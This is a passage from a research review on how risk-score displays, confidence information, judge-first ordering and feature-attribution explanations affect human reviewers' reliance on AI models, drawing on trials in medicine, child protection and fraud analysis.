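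Neither group discussed the predicted probability. The score was more prominent in the Colorado trial, where the probability was in a corner, but Douglas County workers ignored the probabilities even though a chart of them was in the middle of the screen. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may have differed too little across the middle of the scale to seem useful. A whole number is also easier to read aloud and write in the notes. Displaying the percentage more prominently may therefore not be enough to make people use it. Removing the 1–20 score, or replacing it with the probability, would be a stronger test, but neither study tried this.

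### Numbers compared with categories

Few recent experiments directly compare a numerical estimate with a category. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by giving 51 oncologists descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's life expectancy, then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. The prediction took one of three forms: a range in months, such as 18 to 24; a comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as a "poor prognosis"; or both. Every doctor saw each form once, randomly paired with a patient.

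The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a figure from an established prognostic index, which they had adjusted on specialists' advice. Before the doctors saw any prediction, their estimates were accurate 55% of the time.

| Form of the prediction | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Range in months | +27.4 | 16.8 to 38.1 |
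| Comparison with other patients | +2.0 | −11.1 to 15.0 |
| Both | +33.4 | 23.9 to 42.8 |

The comparison alone had almost no effect, but the test favored the range. The researchers asked for an answer in months and centered the range on the figure they counted as correct. For a patient expected to live 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24, and any answer from 14 to 28 counted as accurate. A doctor who copied the algorithm would have scored full marks. The words "poor prognosis" could not help as much with a question about months, though they might have helped a doctor choose which patients to see first.

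Seeing a prediction improved the doctors' estimates, but it changed by only about one percentage point how often they said they would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss plans for future treatment. Because the algorithm was always right, the experiment can't show which format makes a wrong prediction easier to notice.

A score's name may matter less than the number itself. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested quality scores attached to an image-reading model's explanations. It showed people the same numbers under either technical names or the name "AI confidence", and accuracy and over-reliance were nearly identical. Because people saw the numbers in both cases, this result does not justify replacing a number with a word such as "high".

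### Colour

Designers often use colour to show a ranking. In the hospital system described in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, a red icon marked patients in the top 5% for predicted risk of delirium, a state of sudden confusion. A yellow icon marked the next 10%, and everyone else had no icon. Staff could click through for details on any patient. This probably saves time, but a nurse can't tell from a red icon whether the patient's risk is 20% or 80%. The lack of an icon could also lead to errors of omission if staff take it to mean that a patient is safe.

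Colour can show users where to look, but it can confuse them when it conflicts with the order of the items. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, found that they asked for colour to indicate risk or severity. One said that whenever something was red, "my brain just knows" to look there first. Another was confused by a screen where the red items were not at the top because the system had sorted them by a different number.

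These are preferences, and red could draw attention to the wrong case as easily as to the right one. None of the child-protection studies tested colour separately. A fair test would show two groups of reviewers the same scores in the same order, with colour for only one group.

### A track record or a warning about this case

Besides the score, a screen can help people judge how far to trust it by showing the model's overall accuracy or its confidence in the case at hand. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an online experiment with 272 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as their age, education and job. All but a control group received advice from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

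| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the model was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, with the model's accuracy overall and on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people working alone. The general statement made participants more likely to follow the model, but this could not help much, because someone who followed every prediction would have scored 80%, only two points more than the people working alone. To do better, participants needed some indication of which predictions to reject.

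Behzad and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy on similar people by training a second model to recognise where the first tended to go wrong. The second model predicted the first model's errors with only 66% accuracy, yet participants who saw its results did about as well as those who saw the first model's own confidence. Both groups achieved complementarity, scoring slightly higher than both the first model and the unaided participants, but the average lead was only about one case in 40. The researchers did not test whether the lead over the first model could be due to chance. They also recruited the unaided participants separately, which makes that comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

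The researchers chose the cases so that four of the model's eight errors came with low confidence and four with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants who also saw confidence or similar-case accuracy were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Confidence information therefore helps when most of a model's errors come with low confidence, and can do harm otherwise. An organisation can check how confident the model was in its errors on past cases with known outcomes before it displays the score.

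In other experiments, people also responded to displayed confidence, but they did not always make better decisions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low displayed confidence made clinicians trust and agree with the AI less and take longer over the diagnosis. The extra time is useful if it goes to cases the model gets wrong, but it reduces review capacity either way.

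With AI that writes text, designers can attach a warning to the whole answer or to parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that more detailed warnings were not better. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more without helping them catch its errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches to check the facts. They seem to have relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking for themselves.

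People can also fail to follow an AI that they know has a good track record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but were themselves right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer to each question. The more confident they had been in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. Earlier work summarised in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that the effect of a model's stated accuracy on trust depends on how accurate the model appears during the task.

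### A traffic light for doctors

A recent trial with physicians tested an AI's track record and case-specific warnings together. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in the use of AI to two groups. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

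The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The trial tested the two parts only together, so it can't show whether the accuracy record, the light or the combination made the difference. Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that the case-specific light had the larger effect, but their participants were guessing strangers' incomes and received feedback after every answer.

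According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models would rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the system would average the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 88% would produce red and 95% would produce orange. This rule is cautious because even a recommendation that all three models rated very likely to be right would usually come with a warning.

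The light also differs from a model's confidence in its own answer. Two of the three rating models came from other companies, so the light worked partly as a second opinion. That may be a strength, but it may also have made the trial's errors unusually easy to catch, because the researchers had written the mistakes into the recommendations and the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, similar models may fail to catch it.

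Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be with a model good enough to use. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error. If only 5% are wrong, that share falls to 30%, and physicians who keep finding nothing wrong may stop paying attention to the light. According to the registered plan, the trial lasted a single session of about 75 minutes, which is too short to show whether they would.

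The main outcome covered the possible diagnoses a physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A higher score therefore means better reasoning overall, but does not show how many more of the planted errors the physicians rejected. Still, the trial is the best evidence here that a change to the screen can improve professionals' work. A version with four groups (neither part, each part alone, and both) could show which part to keep.

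### From estimating risk to acting on it

Older experiments give a sense of how much presentation can matter. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited online workers to predict either whether defendants would be rearrested or miss court (1,156 people) or whether borrowers would default (732 people). Each person judged 40 real past cases, giving a probability in steps of 10%. The researchers scored each prediction as follows, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

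score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A prediction of 30% earns 0.51 if the borrower defaults and 0.91 if the borrower repays. Green and Chen then calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each form of presentation closed. Showing people the model's number closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for loans. Filling in the model's answer as the default, or adding an explanation, did not differ significantly from showing the number alone. Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's number closed 60% of the gap for defendants and 82% for loans.

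Telling people the true outcome after each prediction did harm, closing only 1% and 33% of the gap. After the first case, participants moved their predictions towards 0% and 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no. An organisation that wants to show reviewers the results of their decisions might do better to group the results, so reviewers can see, for instance, how often cases they rated at 30% turned out badly.

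The difference between the best and worst presentations was equivalent to changing the model's performance by 3.4% for defendants and 4.3% for loans. That is modest, but changing the screen may be cheaper than improving the model. No presentation led people in both settings to rely on the model more when its predictions were better. When the model's estimate was shown as a plain number and was higher than people's usual one, participants moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. The participants were members of the public, and judges or loan officers may behave differently.

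Green and Chen measured predictions in 2019, but a reviewer must also decide how much risk to accept. In experiments released in 2020, they found that seeing a score can make people give risk more weight in their decisions. A judge might put the chance of a missed court date at 30% with or without a score, yet detain the defendant only when the score is shown, because no number is shown for the job or home the defendant could lose. By contrast, the oncologists' estimates improved a great deal but their recommendations barely changed. Testing a new display only by asking reviewers to estimate risk would miss both effects.

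## Should reviewers judge the case before they see the score?

Systems can show reviewers the same display at different times. Often the score appears alongside the case file. Some systems ask reviewers to record their own decision, then reveal the score and let them revise. Others hide the score until the reviewer asks for it, much as the Colorado child-protection teams looked up a family's score after hearing the new allegation. Under the strictest order, reviewers see the score only after filing a final decision, and someone else handles any disagreement.

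The main argument for judging first is that it guards against *anchoring*, the tendency for people's later judgments to stay close to the first number or answer they see. A reviewer who knows from the start that the model rated a case high-risk may notice the evidence that fits and skim the rest. Recording a view first also shows the organisation what the reviewer would have decided alone. However, the extra step may take time, and reviewers who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

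### Anchoring on an X-ray flag

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 dogs' X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the X-rays. The other eight answered first and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

The AI put a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. A finding rated 62% is hardly more likely to be present than one rated 58%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% must come mostly from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI first diagnosed 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Among those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. After allowing for the AI's confidence, the researchers estimated that the triangle added 24 percentage points to the chance of a diagnosis when radiologists saw the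 AI first and 11 points when they judged first.

Anchoring did little harm here, because the AI was 94% accurate and both groups were slightly less accurate (91% for AI-first, 90% for judge-first). On findings that experts usually agree about, the AI-first group did a little better when the AI was right and a little worse when it was wrong. The triangle also had almost no extra influence on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the screen showed.

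The radiologists who judged first kept their independence but hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them. Judging first did not noticeably slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People sometimes abandon a first answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's answer and switched to it in 79% of disagreements. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. Confidence probably explains part of the contrast with the vets. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching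 by about 42%. The vets also had 33 answers per image to reconsider, which is a lot once the work feels finished.

The best result for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, less accurate when they saw it with the clinical information, and least accurate with no advice. Those who judged first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Thinking aloud may have made the physicians engage with the advice more than they would on an ordinary shift.

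*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* suggests that seeing a score early may lead reviewers to give too little weight to other evidence. Radiologists who saw an AI's reading of a chest X-ray made less use of the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Some reduction is sensible, because a more precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the drop was about 2.6 times as large as the researchers' calculations could justify. Judging the case first is a plausible remedy, but the researchers did not test it. They compared radiologists with and without the AI and did not vary when radiologists saw its reading.

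### Where cognitive forcing came from

Hospitals used cognitive forcing before AI, through checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a doctor's first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They suspected that people form a general view of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its recommendations on that basis, rarely thinking through each one.

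The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then update their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

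| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but a good deal remained, since people with no AI did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the meals where the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general, but not much better at telling when it was wrong.

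The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so judging first showed no clear advantage over a button or a delay, at least in an experiment of this size. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A manager who chooses the interface that staff prefer could therefore end up with the one that protects least against the AI's mistakes.

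Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't when the task was to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The two groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient.

Later results with forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. Selective forcing worked better in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Making people pause when their trust in the AI was high reduced misplaced reliance and improved their decisions, while showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when their trust was low made little difference. Forcing probably works best when it targets people who are about to accept an answer without examining it, though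 a live system would need a way to identify them.

### Heart sounds and a failing model

All of these experiments used a model of fairly steady quality. An organisation might care more about whether judging the case first protects it when a model breaks. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November.

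The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw them displayed as graphs, and called each one normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail in steps. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before the recording. The other half listened and answered, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer.

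| Block of ten sounds | AI's answers that were right | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

The unaided figures come from the first answers of the judge-first group, whose accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks. Participants were therefore less accurate than the AI while it worked well, and less accurate than unaided people once it did not. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so final accuracy equals the override rate. Participants followed about 42% of the recommendations in that block.

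Judging first did not help. Over the whole experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the judge-first and AI-first groups. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52.1% and the AI-first group 64.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They report that the difference between the groups changed significantly from block to block (p = 0.037). But their published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the AI-first group's lead in the last block, which is too uncertain to conclude that judging first does harm.

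Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable (41.7% of the AI-first group and 33.3% of the judge-first group).

In the last block, the judge-first participants were more accurate before they saw the AI's answer than after it, so they must have abandoned right answers for wrong ones. Judging first offers little protection if people give up their answer as soon as the AI disagrees. The vets had the opposite problem and barely changed their answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the heart-sound participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, and sooner than their trust in the AI, although their accuracy did not fall. Someone who has been told that the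 AI is 96% accurate and keeps disagreeing with it could reasonably conclude that they are bad at judging heart sounds.

The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. The AI also failed unusually abruptly, reaching total error within 40 cases and always in the same order, whereas a real model might fail slowly or only for some patients. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with graphs from a different recording to give participants another clue that something was wrong, so the AI's bad advice alone can't explain the results there. These limitations don't make judging first a dependable safeguard, since a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice and physicians on a ward have less time to think.

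### The order of opinions in a diagnostic trial

A trial with a much better model found little difference between the two orders. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, physicians could consult the AI from the start. In the AI-second group, they first wrote their own answers, then pasted them into the system with the case and received the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own.

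| | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Either order was clearly better than no AI. The gap of 3.0 points between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10. The AI-first group did better by 8.9% (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and recommended next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. That was one of several secondary measures, so it is more a reason to run another trial than to change a hospital's procedures.

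Physicians who judged first (the AI-second group) benefited from revising. Their marks for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, but the difference was not significant. Six people in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant.

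Judging first also led the AI to anchor on the physician's answers, which could not happen with an X-ray classifier. The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of matched cases where it had not seen the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. A doctor who treats such an analysis as a second opinion may be reading their own diagnoses repeated back to them. In principle, the system can easily avoid this by storing the reviewer's answer and passing it to the model only after the model has produced its own.

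The trial does not perfectly isolate the effect of order. The AI-second group saw the comparison of the two opinions automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the system failed to display it, while for the AI-first group it was optional. The 75% for physicians without AI comes from the AI-second group's initial answers, not from a separate group. Still, early advice did no visible harm when the AI scored higher than unaided physicians. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports a similar result from two laboratory experiments with teams. Teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they were more willing to adopt it, but they put less effort into working out the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their predictions worse.

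### Keeping the score until the decision is filed

If reviewers are bad at revising their judgments, an organisation can use a procedure that doesn't require them to. *Beyond AI advice* describes one in which a person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, another person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When the researchers simulated this procedure with decisions from ten existing datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

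Most of the gain comes from cases where the AI and the person disagreed. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in another 13. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong, so they decided about 17.5 of these roughly 34 cases correctly. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, so they decided about 21 correctly.

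So the tie-breakers were much worse at catching the AI's errors, and did better overall only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. If the model were failing, the procedure could be worse than ordinary advice. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and few agencies have that much spare review capacity.

German breast-cancer screening uses a compromise that requires less work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a system that alerts radiologists only if they have judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI rates it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 proved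 to have cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the programme, so the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

This shows that professionals revise a first judgment in real work, at least when the interruptions are rare and specific. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewers should judge first, because radiologists chose when to use the system and nobody compared the alert with showing the AI's suspicion from the start. The first judgments were also not entirely independent of the AI, which labelled 59% of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before they looked. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

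A score can influence a decision even if it arrives afterwards. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) considers journals that use AI to assess submissions. He argues that an AI report delivered after reviewers submit their opinions can still change what they investigate, if they know in advance which issues it will check. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the statistics might spend longer on the argument or simply skip the statistics.

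The same could happen in a benefits office. If caseworkers know that a model will check bank records after they decide, they have less reason to read the records closely. This is efficient if the model checks them well, but if it doesn't, problems in the records may be missed. Not telling reviewers what the model covers would avoid this, but they might then count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

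Gans also argues that when two people review the same paper, giving the AI's report to only one of them can work better than giving it to both, because a shared report can lead both to make the same mistakes. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish the effect, and the original reviewers had also seen its authors' replies, but an editor who received the first set of ratings could easily mistake them for four independent opinions.

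### Choosing an order

Showing the score first is defensible when the model is clearly more accurate than unaided reviewers and someone other than the reviewer is watching for faults. The heart-sound results make the second condition essential. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers can notice a malfunction more easily than a busy physician because they can track results across many patients. Showing the score first also makes sense when it mainly summarises records the reviewer would otherwise have to search.

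Judging first makes more sense when reviewers are about as good as the model, or have important information that it lacks, and when a wrong decision is serious enough to justify some extra time. It also suits an organisation that wants to know what its reviewers think before the model influences them, although hiding the score on a random share of cases could provide much of the same information. Judging first is not a reliable way to catch a broken model.

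There is less evidence for showing scores only on request. It comes largely from one online experiment about meals, where a button for requesting advice worked about as well as the other forcing designs. Showing scores on request might suit experts who outperform the model on most cases and would find constant advice distracting. But reviewers may not ask for the score when they most need it, because people who are confidently wrong see no reason to look.

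Withholding the score until the decision is final is worthwhile when errors are serious, the model is reliable and a second person can settle disagreements. When staff are scarce, an alert limited to the most serious disagreements keeps part of the benefit. With such an alert, the German radiologists had to reconsider fewer than one case in a hundred.

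## Do explanations help reviewers catch the model's errors?

A reviewer who disagrees with a score has to decide whether it reflects something real or a mistake by the model. Developers add explanations partly to help with that decision. If reviewers can see what raised or lowered the score, they should be able to spot a bad reason.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case where explanations might have helped reviewers catch an error. Models that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned unreasonably low risks to people with asthma. The models had no data about the more intensive care that hospitals routinely give these patients. A doctor who saw "asthma" among the reasons for a low score could tell that something was wrong. Experiments with real reviewers are less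 encouraging.

### What the reviewer sees

A common explanation for a risk score is a *feature-attribution list*, which divides the score among the facts the model used. The invented list below is for an online purchase that scored 580 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where the average purchase scores 300.

| Fact about the purchase | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Delivery address is 900 km from billing address | +110 |
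| Customer opened the account two days ago | +90 |
| Third purchase on this card within an hour | +70 |
| Email address matches the cardholder's name | −45 |
| Purchase is worth $640 | +40 |
| Internet connection is in the same city as billing address | −30 |
| All other facts together | +45 |

*SHAP*, a widely used method, produces such figures by adding facts to the calculation one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected score. A fact's effect depends on which facts were added before it, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order. In a simpler model with two facts, a new account alone raises the score from 300 to 350, a distant address alone raises it to 360, and both together raise it to 500. The new account adds 50 points if it comes first and 140 if it comes second, an average of 95. The address adds 60 or 150, an average of 105. The two averages add up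 to the full 200-point rise, but a reviewer who sees only "+95" and "+105" can't tell that neither fact was very suspicious without the other.

Another method, *LIME*, makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the purchase and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula that approximates the model's scores for similar purchases, and the list shows the weights in that formula.

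Both methods describe how the model reached its score, not whether the purchase was honest. The list above could accurately explain the score of an honest purchase, such as a present for a distant relative.

A language model can turn such a list into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money. In its example, the language model rewrote the variable "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", which had a SHAP value of +0.34, as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". A language model can also judge a case itself and write an argument for its answer, but that argument may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

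### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

*How can I choose an explainer* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution lists on three professional fraud analysts who reviewed card payments to an online retailer. The researchers used only payments that the retailer's model was unsure about, and chose them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 payments from the payment data alone, another 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method designed for models made of decision trees). Each explanation listed six facts, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

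Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45, but it also cut accuracy from 62% to 51%, which is close to chance. The drop in accuracy (p = 0.08) met the researchers' looser-than-usual standard for significance. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. None of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as an improvement.

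*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024) reports a second experiment by some of the same researchers, with the same three analysts and new payments. The researchers used 500 payments for each condition and kept fraud at 15%, its real proportion in the review queue. Analysts could now escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The researchers also added two sham explanations, one listing facts picked at random and the other listing useless facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp.

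| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per payment | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per payment | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
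| With random facts | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The last column was the second experiment's main measure of correct decisions. It estimates the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, so lower is better. With the values the researchers chose, the formula is:

dollar regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments refused + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

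An approved honest payment counts for four times its value because a satisfied customer is likely to buy again. Refusing one costs only 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way and most return. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value in refunds, lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Neither the score nor any explanation significantly changed dollar regret. The score saved 28 seconds per payment, but adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations reduced that saving by about half. At these speeds, an analyst would review about 70 payments an hour with the score alone and 54 with SHAP added.

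### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the difference. In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy by about six points, mainly because analysts refused fewer honest customers. But they still missed about half the fraud, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much per dollar as a wrongful refusal, so dollar regret barely changed. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a queue like this, because an analyst who approved every payment would catch no fraud and still be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

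Whether explanations improve accuracy also depends on the proportion of fraud, even if analysts' error rates stay the same. In the 2021 experiment, analysts caught 36% of the fraud and refused 16% of honest payments with the data alone. With explanations, they caught 26% to 31% of the fraud and refused 10% to 13% of honest payments. At these rates, analysts are more accurate with the data alone when half the payments are fraudulent. If 15% were fraudulent, they would be more accurate with explanations, at 78% to 80% compared with 77%.

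Even after that adjustment, the score alone would have lowered accuracy to 72% in the 2021 experiment, whereas it raised accuracy in the later one. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. Chance could also have contributed, since each of the first two conditions had only 200 payments.

The second experiment is the better guide to real work, but it does not prove that explanations are useless, because its 500 payments per condition included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations, a difference of seven or eight cases that could easily be due to chance. Both experiments also ran the conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the changes in speed. In the second experiment, analysts saw the SHAP explanations before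 the other types and the sham ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the lists.

Analysts still felt more certain with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They rated the sham explanations much lower, so they could tell the two apart, but their decisions were no better with the real ones. Romeo and Conti similarly conclude in their review that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

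One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that the lists gave analysts no new information. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained machine-learning models to detect fraud from the same material the analysts had seen. Models that received the explanations did no better than models that received only the payment data and score. A list might still help a person, unlike a computer, by drawing attention to six facts out of 112. But these payments were difficult for the model to classify, and the reasons for a middling score may point both toward and away from fraud.

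### A biased model and a heatmap

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a model with a known fault, which the fraud experiments had not done. They had 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's prediction.

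| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

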